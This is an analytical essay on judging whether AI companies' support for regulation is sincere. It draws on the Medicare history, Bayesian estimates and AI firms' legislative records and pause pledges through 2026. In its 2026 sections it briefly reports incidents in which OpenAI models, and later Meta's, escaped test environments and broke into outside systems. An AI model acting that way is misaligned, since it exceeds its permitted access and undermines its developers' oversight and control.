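The strategy backfired, which shows that a position can change the law even if nobody sincerely holds it. In March 1965 Wilbur Mills, the committee's chairman, unexpectedly combined Johnson's hospital insurance, Byrnes's plan and a proposal from the American Medical Association (AMA) into one much larger bill. The AMA had spent more than $900,000 advertising that Johnson's bill did too little. Its members and the Republicans now had trouble opposing a bill built from their own ideas.

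Mills rarely mentioned Medicare to business groups in Arkansas and didn't claim credit for it with them even after it passed, but in other speeches he stressed that the elderly needed help. Broockman infers that Mills didn't expect businesses to like the program. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the two "elderly" audiences in Broockman's comparison were a Kiwanis convention and a Lions Club, civic clubs that have always had many businesspeople as members.

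### Reasons to misstate a preference

The business groups overstated their support for a plan because they expected something worse. Broockman compares them to a more recent case, the drug companies that backed the Affordable Care Act of 2010 in return for concessions, although many of them appear to have preferred no act. He describes three other reasons a group might misstate what it wants.

A group may offer support in exchange for access. When control of Congress changes, corporate political committees switch to giving more money to the new majority party, presumably because they want meetings with the people in charge. An AI company that praises a new president's AI plan may also be seeking access.

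A company may also accept a policy it dislikes to influence later politics. Mills appears to have roughly tripled the size of Medicare partly to weaken demand for universal health insurance. An AI company could similarly support a detailed federal testing law now, hoping that Congress would then leave the subject alone for ten years.

The remaining reason leads to the opposite error. A group that likes a bill may threaten to oppose it to get a better one, as liberal Democrats did in 2010 when they demanded a public insurance option. An AI company that testifies against a safety bill might therefore be willing to accept it. Outsiders will misread such a company if they suspect every statement of support but take every statement of opposition as sincere.

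All of these apply even to an organization with no internal disagreement and no one to please. Real organizations also have members, customers and staff who expect them to say certain things.

### The case that business support was real

In *Misrepresented Interests*, Swenson (2018) argues that business was deeply divided over Medicare and that many large corporations genuinely supported it. He accuses other scholars of inferring businesses' opinions from the official positions of national business organizations, and of dismissing evidence of support as camouflage.

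Companies did have a financial reason to want the program. Those that had promised health insurance to their retired workers could shift part of the expense to the government, while smaller rivals without such promises would gain less. Swenson's evidence includes a July 1964 union memo on what the three big American carmakers might save. He also points out that the letter to Byrnes gave its writer's personal opinion, not the NAM's official position. He denies that fear of a worse alternative could explain the shift, because Congress wasn't considering one.

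That last objection is only partly right. Johnson's bill could be the worse alternative if an employer cared mainly about payroll taxes. But Swenson (2019) notes in a later reply, *Health Care Business and Historiographical Exchange*, that Johnson's bill covered only hospital care, while Byrnes's also covered drugs, outpatient services and nursing homes. An employer who cared mainly about the program's size would have had little reason to prefer Byrnes's bill. A researcher has to know which features a group disliked to tell which bill it feared more.

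Broockman (2019), in *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences*, answered by applying the before-and-after comparison to Swenson's evidence. In 1965, 37 state manufacturers' associations endorsed a joint statement that didn't object to the core of Medicare. One of them, the Illinois Manufacturers' Association, had told Congress in January 1964 that Medicare was "socialistic legislation" and that nobody needed it. Broockman also searched state newspapers and the congressional record for evidence on 22 state chambers of commerce whose positions were in doubt, and found no sign that any had supported Medicare.

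Byrnes had recalled that a company, apparently General Motors, thought it "might come out better in the long run" under Medicare. Broockman pointed out that the full remark began with "maybe". He also suggested that General Motors could have played down its objections so that Byrnes would concentrate on fighting a labor bill the company feared more. Swenson called objections like Broockman's "pettifogging quibbles."

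The 2012 article and Swenson differ more widely on a January 1965 survey by the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM). The article described the members as nearly unanimous against Medicare, while Swenson read the same report as showing 36% against it. The NAM didn't say how many were in favor, and Swenson suspects that it left the number out on purpose, though he acknowledges that the report is ambiguous.

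Broockman has the stronger case about the NAM and the Chamber. Both had opposed the idea of Medicare for years, both softened within months of an election that changed the bill's chances of passing, and the NAM's private minutes record why. Swenson is more persuasive in arguing that these organizations didn't speak for every large employer. If a company said nothing in 1963, we can't use this method to tell whether its support in 1965 was new.

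The method can also become impossible to refute if every friendly statement after an election counts as strategic, because no company could then show that it had changed its mind. Deciding beforehand what a sincere change would look like avoids this problem. For example, a company that sincerely came to support compulsory testing should keep supporting it after the threat of stricter rules has passed. Swenson's emphasis on money also helps, because a policy's financial costs and gains for a company show whether it had a reason to want the policy before the politics changed.

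### Running the comparison on an AI company

The Medicare dispute suggests a procedure with five steps:

1. Choose an event that changes what a position costs but not the evidence behind it. The 1964 election added votes for Medicare without making anyone sicker. The presidential election of November 2024 is a similar case for AI. The spring of 2026 is a poor choice, because the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model changed the evidence and the politics together.
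2. Record the company's position from before anyone could see the event coming. In 1960, four years before the decisive election, business groups and the AMA had already backed a small state-run program to head off Medicare. For the 2024 election, the baseline should come from before July of that year, when the Republican platform promised to scrap President Biden's AI order.
3. Compare companies that the event affects to different degrees. A developer with large federal contracts has more to fear from a hostile White House than one that sells mostly to European businesses.
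4. Compare what the company tells different audiences at about the same date. In February 1965 the NAM was urging its members to stop Medicare while one of its staff was praising a version of it to a congressman.
5. List whatever else happened at about the same time, and work out what each cause would predict.

The third step needs a comparison group because some companies would have changed position anyway. Suppose five AI companies sell heavily to the government and five don't. After an election, four of the first group and one of the second stop supporting compulsory testing. If one company in the first group would also have changed without political pressure, the pressure may account for about three of the four changes. With so few companies, one unusual case could change that estimate substantially. The groups may also have differed from the start, since a company that sells to the military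 may never have liked regulation much.

The fourth step is harder with AI companies than it was with the NAM. Outsiders can compare testimony to Congress with warnings to investors, recruiting pages and speeches to customers, but they usually see board minutes or lobbyists' emails only if a lawsuit or leak reveals them. Private documents also need interpretation, as the letter to Byrnes shows, because a lobbyist writing privately to a senator is still trying to persuade him.

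For the fifth step, timing can often separate one cause from another. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, the month Trump took office. A company that became less keen on regulation because of Chinese competition should have changed its position after that release. If it had already changed in November 2024, the release can't be the reason. A new chief executive, a fundraising round or a product close to launch may also explain a shift. An innocent explanation is more believable if the company also acts on it in ways that bring no political benefit.

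Exact wording matters at every step because a company's position can change while its statements still sound alike. A company that "supports federal rules" before an election and "supports a federal framework" afterwards may have gone from wanting compulsory tests to wanting Congress to block state laws.

### What support is worth in each climate

As an illustration with invented percentages, suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a company sincerely supports regulation. In a friendly political climate, 80% of sincere companies and 80% of opportunistic ones would publicly support it. In a hostile climate, 80% of sincere companies still would, but only 20% of opportunistic ones would.

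| Climate | What the company does | Sincere | Opportunistic | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Supports regulation | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 30% |
| Friendly | Doesn't support it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 30% |
| Hostile | Supports regulation | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 63% |
| Hostile | Doesn't support it | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 10% |

Ten speeches in the friendly climate would leave the estimated probability that the company is sincere at 30%, but continued support in the hostile climate raises it to 63%. The estimate is still well short of certainty because one in five opportunists would also have continued their support, perhaps out of habit or because they expected the politics to change back.

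The last row combines companies that go quiet with companies that lobby against the rules they used to support. If 15% of sincere companies and 40% of opportunistic ones would go quiet, silence has a ratio of 0.375 and lowers the estimate to about 14%. If 5% of sincere companies and 40% of opportunistic ones would switch sides, open opposition has a ratio of 0.125 and lowers it to about 5%. A sincere company may reasonably stay quiet for a year to protect its staff and contracts, but it has much less reason to campaign against its own policy.

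The ratio of 4 also depends on the climate being hostile everywhere that matters to the company. If the White House punishes support for regulation but customers and voters reward it, more opportunists will keep supporting it. If half of them do, the ratio falls to 1.6 and continued support raises the estimate only to 41%. The AI companies' situation in the fall of 2026 was probably closer to this case than to the one in the table.

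### How pledges fared in the chemical industry

The 30% starting estimate in the table is a guess, and evidence of how companies in other industries have treated voluntary pledges can help an observer choose a better one. The chemical industry has a long record, although it covers pledges without penalties, not pledges under a new government. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, a program that the American chemical industry's main trade association created in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s.

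All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt the program's ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what procedures companies had to set up, but not how much they had to cut pollution. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the program, but it had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

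Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, cut pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. The study covered 1,500 chemical companies and accounted for plant size and products, as Lenox explained in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties. They say poor performers may join to hide among better ones, and members may skip the expensive work once membership has improved their image. The nuclear power industry's program had stronger enforcement. Its association twice gave its own assessments to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

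The chemical result doesn't show what share of members broke their word, so an observer can't use it to fill in the percentages in a table like the one above. But it suggests starting with a fairly low estimate of the chance that a company will keep a pledge that has no penalty and no outside checks, which describes most voluntary AI pledges since 2023.

The chemical industry's record may not apply to AI. Pollution mostly harms a plant's neighbors, while an unsafe AI model can also hurt the customers who pay for it, so even an opportunistic AI company has more reason to keep some precautions. AI companies also depend on a small number of researchers who can leave for a rival, and outsiders can test a released model more easily than they can inspect a chemical plant. But an AI company that pauses alone risks losing its place among the leaders, and that risk may tempt it to drop a promise more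 than the expense of cutting pollution tempted chemical companies.

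## Positions on regulation, 2023 to 2026

Nearly every leading AI company has said since 2023 that it favors some regulation of AI, but far fewer have supported a particular bill while legislators could still have rejected it. Such support is much better evidence of sincerity, because it can change the outcome and it makes enemies. An endorsement becomes less informative as a bill gets closer to passing. A company that waits until both chambers have passed a bill gets credit as a supporter and risks almost nothing, unless the governor is likely to veto it.

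Company letters about bills are the best record of these positions, because they are dated and companies often state in them what they want changed. Federal lobbying reports are less useful, since a company has to list the bills it lobbied on but not which side it took.

### The record in three climates

| Company | 2023 to October 2024 | November 2024 to early 2026 | Spring to fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
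| OpenAI | Proposed federal licensing; opposed California's SB 1047 | Asked for preemption of state laws; lobbied against SB 53 | Backed several state laws; wanted compulsory federal tests, but no power to block a release |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes to SB 1047, then cautiously favored it | Opposed a moratorium on state laws; endorsed SB 53 | Wanted compulsory outside testing and a way to block dangerous models |
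| Google | Raised concerns about SB 1047 | Supported preemption | Proposed a standards body, voluntary at first |
| Microsoft | Proposed licensing for powerful models | Signed the EU's code of practice | Asked Congress for safeguards against bioweapons |
| Meta | Raised concerns about SB 1047 | Refused to sign the EU code | Argued for wide access to AI |
| xAI | Musk supported SB 1047 | Signed only the safety chapter of the EU code | Sued over a Colorado AI law; Musk praised Google's proposal |

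Washington favored safety in the first period. The White House was hostile to it in the second and still mostly hostile in the third, though by then voters were worried. California had its own politics throughout. The companies wrote their letters on SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, when a Trump victory was already possible, so they are an imperfect baseline.

### OpenAI from licensing to preemption

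In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to issue and revoke licenses for AI development above a certain level of capability. No licensing bill was close to passing, so the proposal carried little risk for OpenAI. In Europe, where legislators were drafting the AI Act, OpenAI asked for less regulation. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which TIME published in June 2023, it argued that its general-purpose models were not in themselves "high-risk", a label that brings much stricter duties under the Act. Both positions could be sincere if OpenAI thought that future models needed a license and its current ones didn't. They are also consistent with OpenAI being more willing to support regulation when it is unlikely to become law.

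California's SB 1047 was a better test. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm. On August 21, 2024, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, while saying it supported federal regulation. Wiener answered that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

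If OpenAI opposed SB 1047 because it sincerely preferred federal rules, it should have pressed for binding federal rules when it next had the chance. An opportunistic company would prefer whichever level of government was least likely to act. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. It asked the federal government to override state AI laws and suggested a voluntary partnership between companies and the government. These proposals fit the opportunistic reading better. OpenAI may have sincerely come to believe that binding rules were too risky because of competition from DeepSeek, whose model had appeared in January, but that can't explain its August 2024 letter opposing SB 1047.

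Congress then considered a moratorium on state AI laws, and in July 2025 the Senate voted it down almost unanimously. The next month OpenAI turned to the states, which PYMNTS described as a reversal of strategy. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025).

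OpenAI had already committed itself to both the EU code and a voluntary testing agreement with the federal government. Under its proposal, the testing agreement alone would have been enough to comply with a new California safety law, so the law would have required almost nothing more of OpenAI. Companies can have honest reasons to dislike duplicate paperwork, and the EU code does contain real obligations, but PYMNTS also reports that OpenAI had lobbied the European Commission to weaken the code.

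Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, on September 29, 2025. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53. A year later Lehane listed it among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". This was accurate by then, but OpenAI had begun supporting the law only after it was enacted.

### OpenAI and the states in 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected AI developers from liability for some catastrophes if they met certain conditions. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on stricter bills, told Fortune (2026) that the bill offered "near total protection from liability" in return for a very weak requirement. OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm.

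Within weeks OpenAI endorsed a different Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and undergo independent audits. *Illinois Legislature passes historic AI bill that would require third-party safety audits* (Perlo, 2026) reported that the state's House passed it on May 27, about two weeks after the endorsement. On June 2 OpenAI wrote that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors". Either its critics had persuaded it, or it had given up on liability protection it was unlikely to get.

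OpenAI's support for SB 315 before the vote was still better evidence of sincerity than anything it had done on SB 53. But the bill added only a modest burden. It largely repeats duties that California and New York had already imposed, and its audit requirement begins only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

OpenAI's federal plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, is the clearest departure from Altman's 2023 testimony. It would require the most capable models to be evaluated before release by CAISI, the federal testing center. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Altman spent that week in Washington asking legislators for more testing money and urging them to reject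 any requirement for government approval, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

In 2023, when licensing had no chance of passing, Altman asked for an agency that could revoke a developer's license. In 2026, after Mythos had frightened officials and legislators were discussing approval, he lobbied against it. This change looks more like opportunism than sincere doubt that a young agency could do the job quickly and well. OpenAI's plan does warn policymakers to be realistic about building a new institution, but it would give CAISI no power to block a release even after CAISI had gained the expertise and staff to carry out the evaluations. A company worried only about competence would have had no reason to rule that power out permanently. OpenAI may instead have sincerely feared that officials would abuse the power for political ends, given how the administration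 was treating Anthropic.

In mid-July, Lehane (2026) praised the laws of California, New York and Illinois in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, but warned other states against "policy creep". He wrote that states shouldn't have to conduct highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better. Later that month, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California's SB 53 didn't cover the incident, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

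On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The changes would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, before any release, and to improve their security throughout development. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

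OpenAI's request was consistent with both sincerity and opportunism. It covered the company's own failure, as a sincere company's proposal would after it had just learned something alarming, but it also asked for monitoring that OpenAI had already begun, as an opportunistic company's would. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the costs could become a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so the costs would give large companies little advantage over smaller competitors unless California extended those duties to smaller companies.

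The timing of the request is another reason for caution. California's legislature had to finish passing bills for the year by August 31, ten days after the request, so the change had very little chance of becoming law in 2026. OpenAI could still be held to the request when legislators return.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) endorsed four more California bills on September 9, after the legislature had passed all four. One of them, SB 813, sets up a process for approving independent organizations to assess AI risks. In July he had wanted to keep technical reviews away from the states. In September he wrote that OpenAI still preferred federal assessments, but that California could lead until Congress acted. He admitted that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of the bills, and attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

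The admission counts slightly in OpenAI's favor, because a company managing its image would more likely have kept quiet. Newsom had vetoed a major AI bill before, so the endorsements could have influenced his decision. But OpenAI gave them after legislators had taken the risk of voting. Its overall 2026 record on state laws fits a company that responds both to evidence and to which bills are about to pass, and these endorsements can't show which mattered more.

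### Anthropic from SB 1047 to its own bill

Anthropic's position on SB 1047 was more cautious than its reputation suggests. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form" but would support the bill if legislators amended it. Its proposed amendments included limiting the state's power to act against a developer before any harm had occurred. Lansing summarizes this as public opposition, which fairly describes the letter's effect but not its content, since Anthropic also called the bill's core aims worthy.

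Legislators adopted many of the amendments. On August 21, the day OpenAI sent its letter of opposition, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain of this. It never plainly endorsed the bill. These two letters might have come from a sincere company with real doubts about the drafting, or from an opportunistic one that wanted a weaker bill and a reputation for responsibility. The second letter is still modest evidence of sincerity, because it set Anthropic apart from most other large developers, which opposed or criticized the bill, and because Newsom had not yet decided.

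The evidence from 2025 is stronger. In June, while Republicans in Congress were trying to pass the moratorium on state laws, Amodei argued against it in The New York Times and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. Anthropic gained little politically from this, since the president's party controlled both houses. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, days before the legislature's final vote (Anthropic, 2025). Complying would be cheap because the law required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing. But endorsing a state AI law had become unpopular with the White House. An opportunistic company would probably have stayed quiet, or asked for preemption as OpenAI had.

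New York's RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, complicates this record. Anthropic now lists it among the laws it has "advocated for", but in June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a revised version closer to SB 53 in December 2025, so Anthropic could honestly have disliked the original and supported the final law. Its list leaves out this history, just as OpenAI's leaves out its lobbying against SB 53.

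In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal framework for developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, and hire an independent evaluator that could publish its disagreements. The government could fine them, stop them from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) called Anthropic's position a "sharply different answer" from OpenAI's on whether anyone should be able to block a release.

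In its framework, Anthropic lists several options for giving an agency the power to block a model, including one in which the agency would have to go to court, and says policymakers could begin with a lighter approach. Some summaries make its position sound more definite. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), for example, reported that Amodei wanted an agency that could block a model "immediately, from Day 1."

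In 2024 Anthropic asked California for less enforcement before harm occurs, but in 2026 it asked Washington for more. The sincere explanation is that models had become much more dangerous, as Mythos showed. There is also a self-interested explanation. By June 2026 Anthropic was already in disputes with the White House over access to Mythos and with the Pentagon over military use. The framework would forbid the agency to favor or penalize a developer for reasons unrelated to its models' evaluations, and would let developers challenge decisions in court. Those protections would help any company, especially one the president disliked. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar complaint that summer, describing Washington's policy as "Regulation without transparent or complete rules", according to a Fortune headline.

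**Preemption.** Both companies would accept a federal law that overrides state laws, but on different conditions. OpenAI (2026) supports preemption of state laws on the same risks once a "comprehensive federal framework" is in place. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposals, and only for the specific functions that law covered. It would also let people keep suing developers under state law.

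Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that on June 4 legislators released the Great American AI Act, which would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of leading developers twice a year. Six days later, as Trump urged Congress to override state laws, Anthropic told Congress not to do so without a "rigorous" federal law, The American Bazaar (2026) reported. In July Lehane called a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan "a productive step forward". Anthropic's stance carried more political risk than Lehane's and matched what the company had said about the moratorium a year earlier, so sincerity explains it better than opportunism.

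Anthropic's public proposals can also be compared with the confidential draft bill it was quietly promoting to legislators in October. The draft would let the government block a model over an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people, seriously injuring that many or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

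Anthropic's draft kept the power to block a release, which OpenAI had rejected, so Anthropic's conduct doesn't resemble that of the business groups that told Congress one thing about Medicare and their members another. But the draft was weaker than Anthropic's public framework in at least one important way, since the framework would let the agency act on a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" even if the harm wasn't imminent. The draft would also let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), whereas in the framework Anthropic had suggested government money or a shared industry fund.

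Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals and contained "sensible policies". A sincere company might weaken a bill to get it past a hostile president, which would make the draft an induced preference, while an opportunistic one might want its name on a law that would rarely constrain it. Anthropic could help outsiders judge which explanation is right by saying publicly which changes it regarded as compromises.

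### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

**Google** has fairly consistently preferred light federal rules. It raised concerns about SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener, according to ThePrint, and supported preemption in its own submission to the White House in March 2025. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, modeled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. The body's reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling a model. That is more regulation than Google had sought before, but the voluntary first stage would require little of the company, and Google would help pay for its own supervisor. Altman, Clark, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised the plan, which suggests that it is unlikely to impose much on their companies soon.

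**Microsoft**, like OpenAI, proposed licensing for highly capable models in May 2023, when no such law could pass. In June 2026 the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, joined Altman and Amodei in signing a letter that asked Congress for safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, 2026). Opposing bioweapons is uncontroversial, so signing that letter is weak evidence of sincerity.

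**Meta** has changed its position least. It told Wiener that SB 1047 would make California unfavorable to AI development, and it refused to sign the EU's code in July 2025. In July 2026 it was still arguing that broad access to AI protects people from control by a few companies and governments. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes that argument, which Zuckerberg published the day after Amodei called for mandatory safety testing. Meta may be sincere, but no political change has tested its position until now, because resisting regulation suited its business throughout and the White House agreed with it from 2025.

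**xAI**'s positions are difficult to separate from those of its founder, Elon Musk. In August 2024, Musk said that California should probably pass SB 1047, which put him at odds with most of the industry. He had warned about AI for years, so his support is decent evidence that the worry was sincere, but the bill would also have burdened OpenAI, the competitor he was suing. Since then, xAI has accepted the safety chapter of the EU code but not the rest, and has challenged Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination in court. Supporting rules on catastrophic risk while opposing rules on discrimination is coherent, but both positions also matched Musk's politics.

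### The calls for regulation in September 2026

The most prominent requests for regulation since 2023 came in September 2026. On September 9, Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before adjourning. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman agreed. Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council on September 23. By then, Trump had dismissed the danger as a hoax.

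Critics alleged several motives besides the midterms and the companies' coming share listings. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war. That would help companies facing complaints about data centers, surveillance and break-ins by their own models. Other experts thought the companies wanted to set the terms of their own oversight, ABC News reported. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, instead blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In August he had already attacked Amodei's proposals as "a DMV for AI" that would leave models in long queues and handicap the country against China, according to Fortune (2026).

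The letters and endorsements from 2024 and 2025 support Anthropic's reply that it had wanted regulation for years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". That reply and OpenAI's mention of its training pause are about conduct and don't address why its position on laws had changed. Amodei had also responded to the charge of seeking power, writing in August that good rules could "institutionally constrain the power of the frontier AI companies" while leaving room for open-weight models, as Fortune (2026) reported. In the same post he supported a body similar to FINRA, which suggests he would accept less than the agency he had proposed in June.

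The September calls are weak evidence of either company's sincerity because so much changed at once. The Hugging Face attack gave a sincere company a new reason to want rules, while worried voters and the share listings gave an opportunistic company new reasons to call for them. Meta disclosed a similar escape by its own models, yet Zuckerberg wasn't among those leading the calls for regulation, so the evidence alone didn't push every company in that direction. But Meta went public in 2012 and had no listing to prepare for, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the other two were sincere.

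A call for regulation in September 2026 is weaker evidence of sincerity than an earlier position that fewer companies shared, as some invented percentages illustrate. Suppose that 60% of sincere companies and 30% of opportunistic ones would have endorsed SB 53 before the final vote, while the White House opposed state laws. The likelihood ratio is 2, so an observer who gave Anthropic a 30% chance of being sincere would raise that to 46%. If 80% of sincere companies and 60% of opportunistic ones would have called for regulation in September 2026, the ratio is only 1.3, and the observer would raise the estimate from 30% to 36%.

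Between July and September, OpenAI moved from warning states about policy creep to endorsing bills it had previously declined to support. It also accepted that shared standards might require development to slow or stop. This shift is consistent with either an honest change of mind after a frightening incident or a change of strategy before a difficult election. Lehane did not propose a regulator with the power to stop a release, which remained the largest gap between OpenAI's position and Altman's 2023 testimony.

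Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions after Trump's rebuke are more informative than the calls themselves. Both signed the voluntary commitment that followed the White House meeting in late September. Anthropic was still promoting a binding bill in October, and OpenAI was preparing to propose mandatory safeguards. A company that wanted only publicity or the president's goodwill could have stopped at the voluntary commitment and declared the problem solved. Their continued efforts count somewhat in favor of both, although by then most forecasters expected a Democratic House that would welcome such proposals.

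### Since the midterms

Two days before the election, OpenAI described a policy and publicity campaign that it would begin right after the vote (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*). The campaign would use proposals OpenAI had been collecting since August, "some new and some repackaged". The main safety proposal was "speed limits", mandatory safeguards to keep people in control of the most powerful systems. Lehane attributed the urgency to "rapidly advancing capabilities". The timing suggests that the new Congress mattered as well, although OpenAI had already asked the old one to act.

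Meta was strengthening its ties with Democrats before the vote. This suggests that it wanted access, which it could seek without changing its view of regulation. When the new period began, legislators already had Anthropic's draft bill, and Google, Microsoft and xAI held the positions they had taken over the summer. A month after the election, there is still little public conduct to compare with any of these plans.

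The election has also made it less risky for companies to support strict AI rules. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress want such rules, while the president prefers light regulation. A company could therefore endorse the strictest bill available in 2027 to please the new majority and count on Trump to veto it. Backing a moderate bill that he might sign would be better evidence of sincerity, because the company would probably have to obey it.

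If OpenAI's speed limits would let anyone outside the company stop a release, it will have returned to something like its 2023 position at a time when Congress might act on it. For Anthropic, the hardest test would be a bill that gave developers predictable federal rules and broad preemption in exchange for weak testing. Such a bill would protect its business from both hostile officials and differing state laws, but Anthropic has said since June that it would oppose it.

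## Promises to pause development

No American law requires an AI company to stop training a model it can't make safe, so outsiders have had to rely on pause commitments, the companies' promises to stop training or releasing models if safeguards aren't ready. Keeping such a promise could cost a company far more than supporting a bill, because its rivals would keep training while it paused.

### Anthropic's promise of 2023

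Anthropic based its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, on what Anthropic (2026) calls if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about such models.

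In the original policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with the safeguards. In a register, this would be a conditional commitment with a weakness in the "who can change it" field, because Anthropic's board could rewrite the policy as long as the company published the change before acting on it.

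The policy had real effects. Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to comply, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to its model Claude Opus 4, at what it later called reasonable cost. About a week earlier, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by the most sophisticated insiders. The original standard may have been impossible for any company to meet, but the change also weakened the requirement just before Anthropic had to meet it.

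### What version 3.0 changed

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates the commitments it will keep regardless of what its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry. Many of the most demanding safeguards are now recommendations. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. According to TIME, Anthropic still said it would delay development if it was leading the race and its leaders thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This promise is much narrower than the one from 2023, and Anthropic decides whether each condition is met.

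Anthropic gave three reasons. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. These problems are a good reason to distrust the thresholds but a weaker reason to drop the pause, since a cautious company could treat an unclear result as a positive one, as Anthropic says it had been doing.

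The second reason Anthropic gave was an "anti-regulatory political climate", openly acknowledging that politics had helped change its position. It had hoped that governments would respond as models crossed each threshold, but the federal government had turned to competitiveness instead. Anthropic then had more to lose by keeping its promise, because if the government wouldn't restrain its rivals, it would have to pause alone. But it kept supporting state safety laws that the White House opposed, so it wasn't simply adopting the administration's views.

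Anthropic also argued that no company could build some of the higher safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This is Anthropic's strongest reason, but it is also the one to which critics have the best answer. The 2023 promise was about what Anthropic would do if it couldn't provide the safeguards, so finding that it couldn't was a reason to expect a pause. Anthropic changed the promise before it reached that point.

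Anthropic no longer thought that stopping would help. In its new policy, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, it argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* replies that this reasoning creates a "vicious cycle", in which each company that loosens its commitments speeds up development, which gives the others more reason to loosen theirs. Both arguments can be right, because a lone pause might achieve little and no company will pause if they all reason this way.

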